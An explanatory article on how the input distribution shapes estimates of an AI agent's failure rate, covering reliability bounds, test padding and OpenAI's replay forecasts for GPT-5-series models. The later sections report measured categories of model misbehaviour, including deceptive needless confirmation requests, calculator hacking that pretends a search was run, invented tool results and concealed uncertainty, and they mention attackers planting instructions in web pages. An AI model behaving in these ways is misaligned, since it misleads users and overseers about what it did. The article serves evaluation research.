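# Where the input distribution comes from when estimating an AI agent's failure rate

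## Why a failure rate needs an input distribution

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks with little human direction by taking actions such as running code, editing files, searching the web or sending messages. A common measure of an agent's dependability is its failure rate, the probability that one unit of use ends in a specified kind of failure. This rate depends on both the agent and its inputs. An agent that almost never fails on routine requests may fail often on hard ones, in which case its failure rate rises with the proportion of hard requests. The input distribution is the probability of each kind of input that the agent will encounter in use. Every estimate of a failure rate assumes an input distribution, even if it is unstated.

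Software engineers faced the same difficulty in the 1980s, and they call the input distribution the operational profile. Musa (1996), in *The Operational Profile*, traces the concept to a 1987 book on software reliability by Musa, Iannino and Okumoto, who wanted testing to resemble real use so that the reliability figures would reflect it. *Quantifying Software Validation* (Musa and Ackerman, 1989) explains that testers can't try every combination of inputs to a program of any size, but they can treat the inputs that arrive in use as random draws, some more frequent than others, and test on draws with the same frequencies. This gives a probability of failure-free operation, with a confidence level, that holds only for that pattern of use.

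### Demand, failure and judging procedure

Before estimating a failure rate, an assessor has to define one unit of use, such as a turn, a task or a session, on which the agent can succeed or fail. Reliability engineers call this unit a demand. The assessor also has to say which outcomes are failures, since an agent that seldom deletes the wrong file may still give wrong answers every day. Finally, the assessor needs a procedure for judging whether the agent failed on each demand. This procedure, which engineers call an oracle, may be an automatic check, a human reviewer or another model.

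Sometimes a demand and a failure are easy to define. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested cooperating agents that look up the official hazard statements for a chemical. Each demand is one substance, which is the complete input to the workflow, and an output fails unless its set of hazard codes exactly matches the European Chemicals Agency's record.

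Conversations are harder to judge. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians agreed with one another 71–77% of the time when rating ChatGPT's replies to people in distress. Judging errors distort the measured failure rate most when failures are rare. Suppose an agent fails on 0.01% of demands, and the judging procedure catches every failure but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the good outcomes. The measured rate would be about 0.11%, eleven times the true rate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report for an April 2026 model, gives an example of a misleading score. The model scored 0.868 on a test of hateful content, below its predecessor's 0.943. OpenAI traced the score to requests for translations of hateful text, which its policies allow.

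### The formula

To combine these pieces, the assessor sorts demands into classes and adds up:

failure rate = sum over all classes of (share of the class × failure probability in the class)

The shares are the input distribution. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses this sum for image classifiers, with small cells of the input space as the classes. Tunctürk and colleagues use it for systems of several agents.

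In a hypothetical example, an agent fails on 0.1% of routine demands, 2% of complex ones and 20% of hostile ones, where someone is trying to make it misbehave. Two customers use this same agent.

| Class | Failure probability | Share, customer A | Contribution | Share, customer B | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.1% | 90% | 0.090% | 80% | 0.080% |
| Complex | 2% | 9.9% | 0.198% | 19% | 0.380% |
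| Hostile | 20% | 0.1% | 0.020% | 1% | 0.200% |
| All demands | | 100% | 0.31% | 100% | 0.66% |

Customer B sees more than twice the failure rate of customer A with identical software. Hostile demands cause about 6% of the failures at A and 30% at B, so the two customers would benefit from prioritizing different repairs. A tester who took equal numbers of demands from the three classes would report a failure rate of 7.4%. That figure is correct for the test profile, the mix of demands in the test, but about 24 times too high for customer A. Zhao and colleagues point out that the score from an ordinary accuracy test estimates reliability in use only if the test set statistically represents the operational profile. Developers often collect data in balanced proportions instead, so that a model learns every category.

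Each class probability also depends on the distribution of inputs within the class. The 2% for complex demands is an average over all the requests in that class, including their different wordings. Tunctürk and colleagues therefore want classes whose members are about equally difficult, which is hard to achieve for a language model. In one experiment by Sclar and colleagues, changing the prompt format without changing the meaning moved LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. If customer B's staff phrase their complex requests differently from customer A's, the 2% may not apply to customer B either.

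### Turns, tasks, sessions, users and hours

The same record of use gives different failure rates depending on whether failures are counted per turn, per session or per week. An agent that fails on 0.1% of turns, independently each time, fails at least once in about 2% of twenty-turn sessions. Someone who holds five such sessions a week has a 9.5% chance of encountering a failure that week. Real failures tend to cluster, because an early mistake spoils the turns after it, so fewer sessions would contain a failure at the same per-turn rate. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore includes both the number of future tasks and the operational profile in its formal definition of reliability for language models.

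A class's share also depends on the unit being counted, such as users or messages. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared among 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users but in 0.01% of messages. For suicidal planning or intent, the figures were 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages, though the message count used a wider definition that included implicit signs and thoughts of suicide. The unit can also change how two models compare. On conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, OpenAI found that individual claims by GPT-5.5 were 23% more likely to be correct than those by GPT-5.4, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often. GPT-5.5 makes more claims per response, so each response has more chances to contain an error.

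Each unit calls for a different distribution. A rate per turn requires typical messages and the conversations that led up to them. A rate per task requires the mix of tasks and a rule for where a task ends, including how to treat tasks that users abandon. A rate per session also requires the length of sessions and the order of events within them. A rate per user depends on how unevenly people use the agent, since a few heavy users can account for most of the turns. A rate per hour depends on workload; Musa and Ackerman preferred hours of processor time to calendar time because a program can't fail while it isn't running. For attackers, who can try again, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a whole budget of attempts as the unit and counts the model as successful only if it withstands all of them.

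### Finding faults and estimating rates

Developers do much of their testing without an input distribution because they are looking for things to fix. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) separates debug testing from operational testing. Debug testers choose inputs that seem likely to break the program, while operational testers draw inputs at the frequencies they expect in use and wait for failures.

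A team could repair well over half of a product's known faults and leave its users' experience almost the same. The classic evidence comes from Edward Adams, who traced several years of reported failures in nine widely used IBM products to their origins. Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control*, print the data, grouped by how often a fault surfaces. In each product, about a third of the faults belonged to the rarest group, whose faults each surfaced about once in 5,000 years of use. The two rarest groups together accounted for 61.6% of all fixes but only 2.9% of the failures that a typical user would see. The two most frequent groups accounted for 1.4% of fixes and 53.7% of those failures.

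Cobb and Mills calculated that usage-based testing lengthens the time between failures 21 times as effectively as testing designed to cover every path through the code. That ratio calls for some caution, because it assumes that path-covering tests find rare and frequent faults with equal ease, and because Cobb and Mills advocated a development method centred on usage testing. Frankl and colleagues compared the two approaches in mathematical models and found cases where each delivers the more reliable program. They were firmer about measurement, concluding that debug testing, such as path coverage, gives no defensible estimate of the resulting reliability, however much it improves the program.

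Faults that cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of use, on average, can still matter. Adams's figures describe a single user's experience, and if 100,000 copies of a program run all year, such a fault will cause about twenty failures among them. The figures also don't account for how serious each failure is. A fault that leads an agent to wipe a company's database would be worth fixing at almost any frequency.

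AI developers publish error rates both for deliberately hard prompts and for ordinary traffic. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.822 for harassment on a challenge set of prompts that earlier models had handled badly, meaning about 18% of its responses broke the rules. On a sample meant to represent ordinary traffic, OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of turns would be flagged for potential harassment, which is lower by a factor of roughly 320. The two figures are compatible because most ordinary turns have nothing to do with harassment but still count in the second figure's denominator. The second figure is less reliable, and OpenAI describes the method behind it as experimental, but it is the only one of the two meant to estimate the failure rate in use. The GPT-6 Astra card of September 2026 repeats the warning that error rates on the hard prompts are "not representative of average production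 traffic".

### Whose failure rate?

Zhao (2026) argues in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that a failure rate for "the model" has no clear meaning, because the rate depends on the mix of inputs and the mix depends on who is using the system. Dependability standards define reliability as performing as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions. Software does not wear out, but a fixed, deterministic program with a fault fails every time it receives an input that triggers the fault. What is uncertain is which inputs trigger it and which inputs the program will receive, so one user can meet the fault constantly while another rarely does. A language model's random variation from run to run complicates the modelling, but Zhao sees no reason for it to change what reliability means.

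In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022) already called reliability a "user-centred" property, in line with older software research. Zhao adds that users differ in what they require as well as in what they ask. A reply that one customer finds acceptable may count as a failure for another, so both terms of the formula can differ between groups of users.

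For practical use, Zhao proposes claims much narrower than a benchmark score. In a hypothetical example, a company will accept a customer-support model for billing disputes only if the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of a serious failure per conversation with its own customers is below 2.5%. Tests give an estimate of 1.8% with an upper bound of 2.9%. The estimate is below the limit, but the company should reject the model because there is too little evidence to put the upper bound below it too.

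General scores can be enough to rank two models. If one model fails less often than the other in every class of demand, it has the lower failure rate under any mix of those classes, so the ranking needs no input distribution. Zhao accepts that benchmarks are useful for comparison. But a ranking doesn't give a failure rate, and if each model does better in some classes, the ranking depends on the mix. A more practical difficulty is that few individual users generate enough failures to measure, so "user" has to mean a stated population. Zhao suggests statistical models that use data from larger groups to improve the estimates for small ones. The proposal is a research agenda, and nobody has yet tested it as a whole.

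### What an agent takes as input

Zhao limits the argument to language-model services and leaves agents for later work, because an agent's input includes more than what the user typed. A coding agent also takes in the files in its workspace, which people and other agents may be changing while it works. Tool results are also inputs, as are web pages and emails, some of which contain instructions planted by an attacker. Permissions count as input too, because the same request is a different demand for an agent that can delete records than for one that can only read them.

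Small changes in these surroundings can make an agent fail more often. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) rerun an agent's tasks with timed-out tools, reordered data fields, altered date formats or rephrased requests, and divide the success rate under each disturbance by the success rate without it. This ratio measures how much a disturbance lowers the success rate, but calculating the overall failure rate also requires knowing how often the disturbance happens. Suppose an agent completes 90% of its tasks normally and 72% when a tool breaks, a ratio of 0.8. The agent fails on 10.9% of all tasks if tools break in 5% of them, and on 15.4% if tools break in 30%.

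An agent's inputs can also include messages from other agents. Tunctürk and colleagues note that an upstream agent may pass on a result that is wrong but well formed. Having several copies of the last agent vote cannot remove an error that all of them received, so the demands on the last agent depend on how reliable the earlier agents are.

An agent also affects its own later inputs. The search result it opens determines which page it reads, and if it asks a clarifying question, it gets an answer that would not otherwise exist. A list of opening messages and their frequencies is therefore not enough. The input distribution has to cover both the starting situations and how files, tools and people respond to what the agent does.

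No one knows the input distribution exactly, so assessors approximate it from several kinds of source. Recorded usage gives real frequencies, but from an earlier period and usually from an earlier model. Assessors can also deliberately oversample rare or failure-prone demands, then use importance weighting to adjust the results to real frequencies. Experts and intended users can estimate how often each kind of demand will occur, and before a first release these estimates are often the only source available. Simulated users, typically language models with written instructions, can hold whole conversations that react to the agent, but someone still has to choose how common each kind of conversation should be. Attackers pick inputs for their effect, so they have no stable frequencies to record, and adversary models start instead from what an attacker wants, knows and has the resources to try.

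## What theory says about the cost of a wrong distribution

Each of these sources gives an input distribution that is wrong to some degree. Two inequalities bound the resulting error in the estimated failure rate. Both follow from the sum over classes given earlier and assume that each class has the same failure probability in testing as in use, so that only the classes' shares of the inputs differ.

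### The distance bound and the ratio bound

Shares add up to 100% in testing and in use, so whatever some classes gain, others lose. The amount that moves is the total variation distance between the two mixes. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes it informally as the largest possible difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. At worst, all of that share moves from the class where the agent fails least to the class where it fails most. This gives the distance bound:

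error in the failure rate ≤ total variation distance × (highest class failure probability − lowest)

Suppose a developer measures the failure rate on customer A's mix from the earlier example and then sells the agent to customer B. Compared with A's mix, B's has 10 percentage points less routine use, 9.1 points more complex use and 0.9 points more hostile use, so the distance between the two is 10%. The class failure probabilities range from 0.1% to 20%, a spread of 19.9 points. The error is therefore at most 10% of 19.9, or 1.99 points, and the actual error is 0.35 points.

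A developer who doesn't know the class failure probabilities has to assume the largest possible spread, from 0 to 100%. The upper bound on the new error rate then becomes the old rate plus the total variation distance. This is a simple bound from the machine-learning literature, and *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (2020) credits it to Ben-David and colleagues. For customer B, the bound is 10.3%, while the true rate is 0.66%.

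The ratio bound comes from multiplying and dividing each term of the formula by the tested share:

true failure rate = sum over all classes of (true share ÷ tested share) × (tested share × failure probability)

Putting the largest ratio in place of all the others can't lower the sum, and the remaining terms add up to the measured rate. So

true failure rate ≤ measured failure rate × largest ratio of true share to tested share

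The routine class's share for customer B is 0.89 times its share for customer A. The ratio is 1.9 for the complex class and 10 for the hostile class. Customer B's failure rate is therefore at most ten times customer A's, or 3.1%, and at least 0.89 times customer A's, or 0.27%. In this example, the ratio bound is looser than the distance bound of 2.3%, but it doesn't require the developer to know how often the agent fails in each class.

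### Rare failures

Suppose an agent fails on one demand in a million during testing, and the real mix of demands differs from the tested one by a total variation distance of 1%. If the failure probability of each class is unknown, the distance bound allows a true rate of just over 1%, about 10,000 times the measured rate. If no class has more than doubled its share, the ratio bound limits the true rate to two in a million.

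The distance bound is so loose because total variation measures only how much share moves, not where it goes. Moving a percentage point from summarizing emails to drafting them may hardly affect the failure rate. If that point instead moves to a class that made up 0.001% of demands and on which the agent always fails, the class grows about a thousandfold and the failure rate rises to about 1%. The bound must hold for both shifts, so it has to be loose enough for the second. *Domain Adaptation* (2009) also finds the bound uninformative in general, because the distance can be large even when the old data suit the new task well, and proposes a distance better matched to the learning task.

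For rare events, the relative change in the probability matters more than the absolute change. *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues, 2018) shows that a standard statistical bound on this relative change grows as one over the square root of the event's probability. For a one-in-a-million event, that is a factor of about 1,000. The paper's own bound grows much more slowly, and in a simple case with normally distributed terms the factor is about 5. Using this bound requires a mathematical model of how the distribution varies, which would be hard to write down for an agent's users.

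The ratio bound fails when a class occurs in use but not in testing, because the ratio is then infinite. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) describes a more general case, in which all the failures lie in a region that real use almost always reaches and tests almost never do. Because this case is possible, a test with no failures puts no limit on the failure rate in use without an assumption linking the two distributions. Kaur also compared two public sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. The test prompts were 3.1 to 3.5 times as similar to one another as they were to the real queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the test prompts resemble real attacks.

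### Failure-free tests under a different mix

Both bounds treat the measured rate as exact, but a tester can run only a limited number of tests and may see no failures. After N independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/N. For other confidence levels, it is about ln(1/α)/N, where α is 5% for 95% confidence and 1% for 99%. Nuclear engineers rely on this kind of calculation. The computer-based protection system at the Sizewell B power station in England went through 5,000 simulated demands to support the claim that it would fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The calculation assumes that the tests have the same mix of demands as real use.

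Bishop and Povyakalo (2017), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, work out what failure rate the same tests support if real use has a different mix of inputs. Suppose input class i has n_i tests, a share p_i of real use and an unknown failure probability q_i. The chance of passing every test is the product of (1 − q_i)^n_i over all classes. At 95% confidence, the assessor rules out any set of failure probabilities that would give less than a 5% chance of passing every test, then finds the highest failure rate in real use among the sets that remain.

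Because (1 − q)^n is never more than e^(−qn), every remaining set satisfies a simple condition: the sum of n_i × q_i is at most ln(1/α), or about 3.0. That sum is the number of failures the tests should have produced on average. In other words, a clean run could plausibly have hidden up to three expected failures. The worst possibility is that all three belong to the class where they do most damage in use, which is the class with the most use per test. Hence

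upper confidence bound = largest value of (p_i ÷ n_i) × ln(1/α)

If the tested mix matches the true mix, p_i ÷ n_i is 1/N for every class and the formula gives the usual result. A mismatch multiplies the bound by the largest ratio of true share to tested share, just as in the ratio bound. This factor is the same at every confidence level. The formula is too cautious, by a large margin if the worst class has very few tests.

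In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, a system passes 3,000 tests, divided among five classes in proportion to their expected use: 234, 540, 6, 720 and 1,500. The 95% bound on its failure probability is just under 0.001. The third class gets six tests because the testers expect it to make up 0.2% of use. If ten percentage points of use move to it from the fifth class, it makes up 10.2%, which is 51 times the expected share. The formula then raises the bound to 0.051, while an exact calculation gives 0.040.

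Only six of the 3,000 tests covered the class that makes up 10.2% of demands. A system that fails on 39% of the demands in that class still has a 5% chance of passing all six, and those failures would amount to 4.0% of all demands. The other 2,994 tests don't lower this figure, because none of them covered that class. Bishop and Povyakalo describe the loss as a fall in the number of relevant tests. A sample with the right proportions would include six tests from this class if it had about 59 tests in total, so the 3,000 tests are now equivalent to about 59.

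An earlier formula by Ehrenberger averages over the classes, which hides this problem. In this example, it gives about 0.006, less than a sixth of the exact bound.

Extra tests of the rare class, which Bishop and Povyakalo call padding, remove most of the risk. With 300 more tests of the third class, ten points of use can move into it without raising the bound above 0.001. The most damaging ten-point shift is then into the first class. That shift would increase the class from 7.8% to 17.8% of use and raise the bound to about 0.0023. (The paper's table prints 0.0022, but its formula and text give an increase by a factor of 2.3.) Adding 300 tests to every class, 1,500 in all, keeps the bound at 0.001 whichever class gains the ten points.

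### Rescaling by the code that runs

Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, had earlier approached the problem through the program's code. The paper starts from a bound in Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction*, on the failure rate of a program whose developers fix faults as they appear. A fault that causes failure with probability λ per test survives T tests with probability (1 − λ)^T, so the probability that it makes the next test fail is λ(1 − λ)^T. Testers will probably have found a fault with a large λ already, and a fault with a tiny λ seldom causes failure. The probability is therefore highest at an intermediate value, λ = 1/(T + 1), where it is still less than 1/(eT), with e about 2.718. A program that started with N faults therefore fails on the next test with probability below N/(eT).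 For ten faults and 10,000 tests, that is about 0.0004.

Bishop adjusts this bound for a new input distribution by counting how often each segment of code runs per test. If a segment runs five times as often in use as in testing, a fault in it should cause about five times as many failures. Nobody knows where the remaining faults are, so Bishop assumes that every line is equally likely to contain one and averages the use-to-testing ratios of the segments, weighted by segment length.

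Bishop's smallest example is a program with a ten-line opening segment that always runs, followed by one of two ten-line branches. If testers use each branch half the time and users take one branch 99% of the time, the ratios of operational use to test use for the three segments are 1, 1.98 and 0.02. They average 1, so the bound doesn't change. If testers instead take one branch 99% of the time and users divide evenly, the ratios are 1, about 0.5 and 50, with an average of 17.2. These figures average over the possible locations of a fault. If the program's only fault is in the rarely tested branch, its failure rate rises 50-fold, whereas after even testing no fault could cause failures more than twice as often as it did in testing.

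Bishop then tried the theory on a reactor-shutdown program with 12 known faults. Tests concentrated on mid-range inputs never ran six of the program's 140 reachable segments, and the predicted factor for a move to extreme inputs was 346. When the tests were spread evenly over the input range, the largest predicted factor was 1.21. Bishop also used the measured frequency of each fault to calculate the failure rates after a switch between mid-range and evenly spread inputs, and they stayed within the rescaled bounds in both directions. A European Space Agency program with 28 known faults gave similar support.

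Even so, Bishop advises adding tests of the least-used code to a realistic set, rather than replacing realistic tests with evenly spread ones. Loops, shared subroutines and decisions that depend on one another make a perfectly even test profile unlikely in a real program.

### Which assumptions hold for language-model agents

The 2002 method doesn't work for a language model, because the model runs broadly the same computation for every request and has no neglected branch for a tester to find. Testers could still apply it to the ordinary code around the model, such as the routines that call tools and read their results. The N/(eT) bound also assumes that developers can remove one fault without affecting the others, but retraining a model to prevent one kind of failure may change its behaviour elsewhere.

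Bishop and Povyakalo's formula is a better candidate because it needs only classes of demand. But it applies only to test runs without failures, and an agent that fails on 0.31% of demands, as at customer A, would fail about nine of 3,000 tests. The formula is therefore mainly useful for severe failures, such as deleting a database, where a run without failures is realistic. It also depends on three assumptions about the demands.

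**Disjoint classes.** Each demand has to belong to exactly one class, and the assessor has to be able to tell which. Tunctürk and colleagues' chemical-hazard experiment separated substances with one official hazard statement from those with several. The number of statements is part of the answer the agent is supposed to find, so an assessor couldn't use it to sort incoming requests and would need a substitute, such as the size of the molecule. A longer session may also open with a routine request and become hostile when the agent reads a web page containing planted instructions. Counting every such session as hostile makes the classes disjoint, but the share of hostile sessions could then change when a new version of the agent opens different pages, even if the users stay the same.

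**A constant failure probability within each class.** Demands in a class can vary in difficulty as long as testers sample them as users do, because the average failure probability is then the same in testing as in use. Differences in wording can break this condition. If customer B's wording doubles the failure probability for complex requests from 2% to 4%, customer B's failure rate rises from 0.66% to 1.04%. This increase is slightly larger than the effect of moving from customer A's mix to customer B's. Zhao proposes modelling this variation with a second distribution, which describes how a given group of users words and formats each demand. If its frequencies are unknown, the assessor would take the worst result over a set of plausible frequencies.

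Dividing the demands into smaller classes makes each class more uniform but leaves fewer tests per class. With 500 classes, 3,000 tests average six per class. Allowing for growth of one percentage point in any class would take 30 extra tests per class, or 15,000 in total.

**Independent trials.** A nuclear protection system resets after each demand, so one test doesn't influence the next. Agents may carry memory between tasks, and evaluators often run the same task several times. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) measured how similar these repeated runs are, using the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. It ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks that require reasoning and tools.

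Kaur gives the usual correction, which divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. At GAIA's correlations, running 300 tasks ten times each would be equivalent to about 380 to 800 independent tests, not 3,000. If no run failed, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would then be between 0.004 and 0.008 instead of 0.001. These figures are rough because the correction is approximate and the correlations come from tasks that agents often fail. The correlations may be different for rare, severe failures.

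The experiment by Tunctürk and colleagues shows how much the choice of unit can affect a failure estimate. They made 267 usable calls on nine substances and put the effective sample size between 9 and 267. The highest estimate of the best model's failure probability was 0.036 when they treated each call as independent and 0.335 when they counted each substance once.

Stronger dependence can make further testing pointless. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) consider an assessor who believes that tests are independent but allows a 5% chance that they are positively correlated, and calculate the lowest confidence in the system consistent with this belief. As failure-free tests accumulate, that confidence rises to a peak and eventually falls towards zero, because a very long run without failures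 starts to suggest that the tests are too easy or that the judging procedure is missing failures. This is the worst case, in which the correlation may be perfect, and the fall comes later for an assessor who starts with less doubt about independence or more confidence in the system. The doubt is reasonable for agents, since a model that judges the outcomes could miss the same kind of failure every time.

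### What extra tests of rare classes buy

Padding adds tests that contribute little if the expected distribution is right, but limit how much the confidence bound rises if it is wrong. The table applies Bishop and Povyakalo's formula to their five classes and adds a plan that spreads the original 3,000 tests evenly. Each figure is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate after a run with no failures.

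| Test plan | Total tests | Expected mix | Worst ten-point shift into one class | Any mix at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to expected use | 3,000 | 0.0010 | 0.051 | 0.50 |
| 300 extra in the rarest class | 3,300 | 0.0010 | 0.0023 | 0.013 |
| 300 extra in every class | 4,500 | 0.0008 | 0.0010 | 0.0098 |
| 600 in each class | 3,000 | 0.0025 | 0.0030 | 0.0050 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first 300 extra tests, which add 10% to the total and cut the worst ten-point result by a factor of 22. A tester who can't run any extra tests can move some existing tests from the common classes to the rare ones. Spreading the 3,000 tests evenly makes the bound for the expected mix 2.5 times as high, but the bound hardly rises when the mix changes. The extra tests don't distort an estimate of the failure rate as long as the tester uses importance weighting to restore the real frequencies.

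Keeping the bound at 0.001 for every possible mix would take about 3,000 tests of each class, or 15,000 for five classes. Bishop and Povyakalo also describe a policy that needs far fewer tests, with a minimum of five per class. For 50 very rare classes, it adds at most 250 tests to the 4,600 needed for 99% confidence in a failure rate of 0.001. But five tests in 4,600 protect the bound only while a class stays below about 0.11% of demands, so the policy would help little if attackers found a weakness in one class and raised it to 10% of demands.

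The tester therefore has to decide how large a shift to allow for, and usage records help with only part of that decision. Tunctürk and colleagues convert the counts in a log into a range for each class's share. With one common setting, a class that appears twice in 1,000 records has an expected share between 0.2% and 0.4%, so sampling error alone might double the bound. The range is valid only if future demands come from the same distribution as the log, so it doesn't account for new customers or new attacks.

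Each test of an agent can also be costly. Mustahsan and colleagues ran most agents 64 times per question but a more expensive research agent only eight times, and used 50 of the 824 questions in one benchmark to save money. When results vary much more between tasks than between repeated runs of the same task, they recommend spending a limited budget on new tasks. In their example, running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten tasks 40 times each. For the same reason, padding a test set with 300 repeats of six known examples would give much weaker evidence than 300 different demands. Testers also have the fewest real examples to copy for rare classes, so someone usually has to write the extra demands without knowing what most of the real ones look like.

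## Replaying recorded conversations to forecast failure rates

A company that already runs a chatbot can use its recorded conversations as the input distribution for its next model. In a deployment simulation, the company replays these conversations up to a user's message, lets the new model write the next response and counts the failures. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) reported how well this method had forecast failure rates for OpenAI's GPT-5 series in ChatGPT.

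Three members of the team published an earlier version of this work in December 2025, *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations*. It described two deceptive habits of GPT-5.1, asking users for unnecessary confirmation and using a calculator tool to avoid citing sources. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the replays in that work could predict whether a failure rate was about to rise very significantly. The team's 2026 paper attempts the harder task of forecasting the rates themselves.

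### How a replay works

The team draws user turns uniformly at random from recent conversations with the old model. Suppose a user sent GPT-5.2 ten messages and the team draws the fourth. The prefix is then the user's first four messages and GPT-5.2's first three replies. The team discards the rest of the conversation, and the new model answers the fourth message in an environment that imitates the real product as closely as possible.

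An automated audit then searches the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. The team adds the important ones to its list of categories and freezes a grading prompt for each category, because a change in the graders could change the measured rate even if the model behaved exactly as forecast. The forecast for each category is the share of responses that the grader flags. After release, the team runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the results with the forecasts.

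Uniform sampling gives the test the same mix of demands as the old model's traffic, so the results need no reweighting. The forecast will be accurate if users bring similar conversations to the new model and the replay environment behaves like the real one.

### The test on GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 were with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The team tracked 11 categories of unacceptable content, such as hate and harassment, and nine categories of misaligned behaviour, such as inventing a tool's results. GPT-5 Thinking graded every response.

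The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team publicly registered its forecasts and statistical tests on March 6, 2026. It then made the replay environment more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the model's release. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until April 21, so the new forecasts were still blind to the results. Williams and colleagues say the first registration came before the release, but OpenAI's system card for the model is dated March 5, a discrepancy that doesn't affect the blinding.

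The team compared the replays with two simpler ways of forecasting. One assumes that each failure rate will be the same as the previous model's. The other starts from failure rates on OpenAI's challenge sets of hard prompts, which cover nine of the 20 categories, and converts them into rates in use. For each category, the team fitted a straight line between the logarithms of the two rates for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, then used it to forecast GPT-5.4's rate in use. Forecasts from a line fitted to three points are unreliable. For example, GPT-5.4 had no failures on the challenge set for non-violent wrongdoing, and the line gave a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000 responses. The real rate was 11.4, and the replay forecast was 12.0.

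### Forecasting the direction of change

A developer deciding whether to release may mainly want to know which failures will become more common. In the nine categories with a challenge set, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 over the three releases. The replays correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the challenge sets correctly predicted seven (54%). Across all 20 categories, the replays correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the changes of at least this size.

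Three of the challenge sets' six misses were in the extremism category. No model failed on any extremism prompt, so the challenge set showed no change each time, and the team counted that as a wrong answer. Without extremism, the replays got nine of ten large changes right and the challenge sets got seven. If small changes count as well, the replays got 17 of 24 right and the challenge sets got 16. A challenge set that no longer provokes failures can't show a change. This is a real weakness, but harder prompts might fix it.

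Most of this evidence is also retrospective. A forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* attributes the 92% to the GPT-5.4 study, but only four of the 13 large changes came with that release. The replays correctly predicted all four, and the challenge sets correctly predicted two.

### Forecasting the rates

The team compared forecast and real rates for 20 categories in each of three releases, making 60 pairs. The correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a blog post about the research, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. With an error of that size, the forecast for a real rate of 10 per 100,000 would be 15 or about 7 per 100,000.

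Both figures are less impressive than they look, because some kinds of failure are always much more common than others. The real rates for GPT-5.4's 20 categories ranged from about 2 to 322 per 100,000, so anyone who knew which categories were usually common would get a high correlation. The published GPT-5.4 rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the replay forecasts and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates, with a median error of about 1.5 for both.

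The table shows flagged responses per 100,000 for eight of the 20 categories. The replay forecast was more accurate than the old rate in the first four and less accurate in the last four. Calculator hacking means that the model used the browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search.

| Category | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
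| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Fifteen of the 20 replay forecasts came within a factor of two of the real rate, compared with 13 of the old rates. But in the worst replay forecast, calculator hacking was 21 times as common as predicted, whereas the largest error from using an old rate was a factor of about five. Twelve of the 20 replay forecasts were too low, including eight of the 11 for unacceptable content. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates when a company is deciding whether to release a model.

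The registered tests scored each forecast by how improbable it made the number of failures that the graders later found. The team averaged the difference in score between two methods over all nine categories. If neither method were better, the difference in each category could just as easily have had the opposite sign, so the team recalculated the average for all 512 possible combinations of signs. In the final comparison with the challenge sets, 24 combinations favoured the replays at least as much as the real result did, so p = 24/512, or 0.047.

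| Version of the forecasts | Better than old rates | p | Better than challenge sets | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 6 | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| April 20 | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

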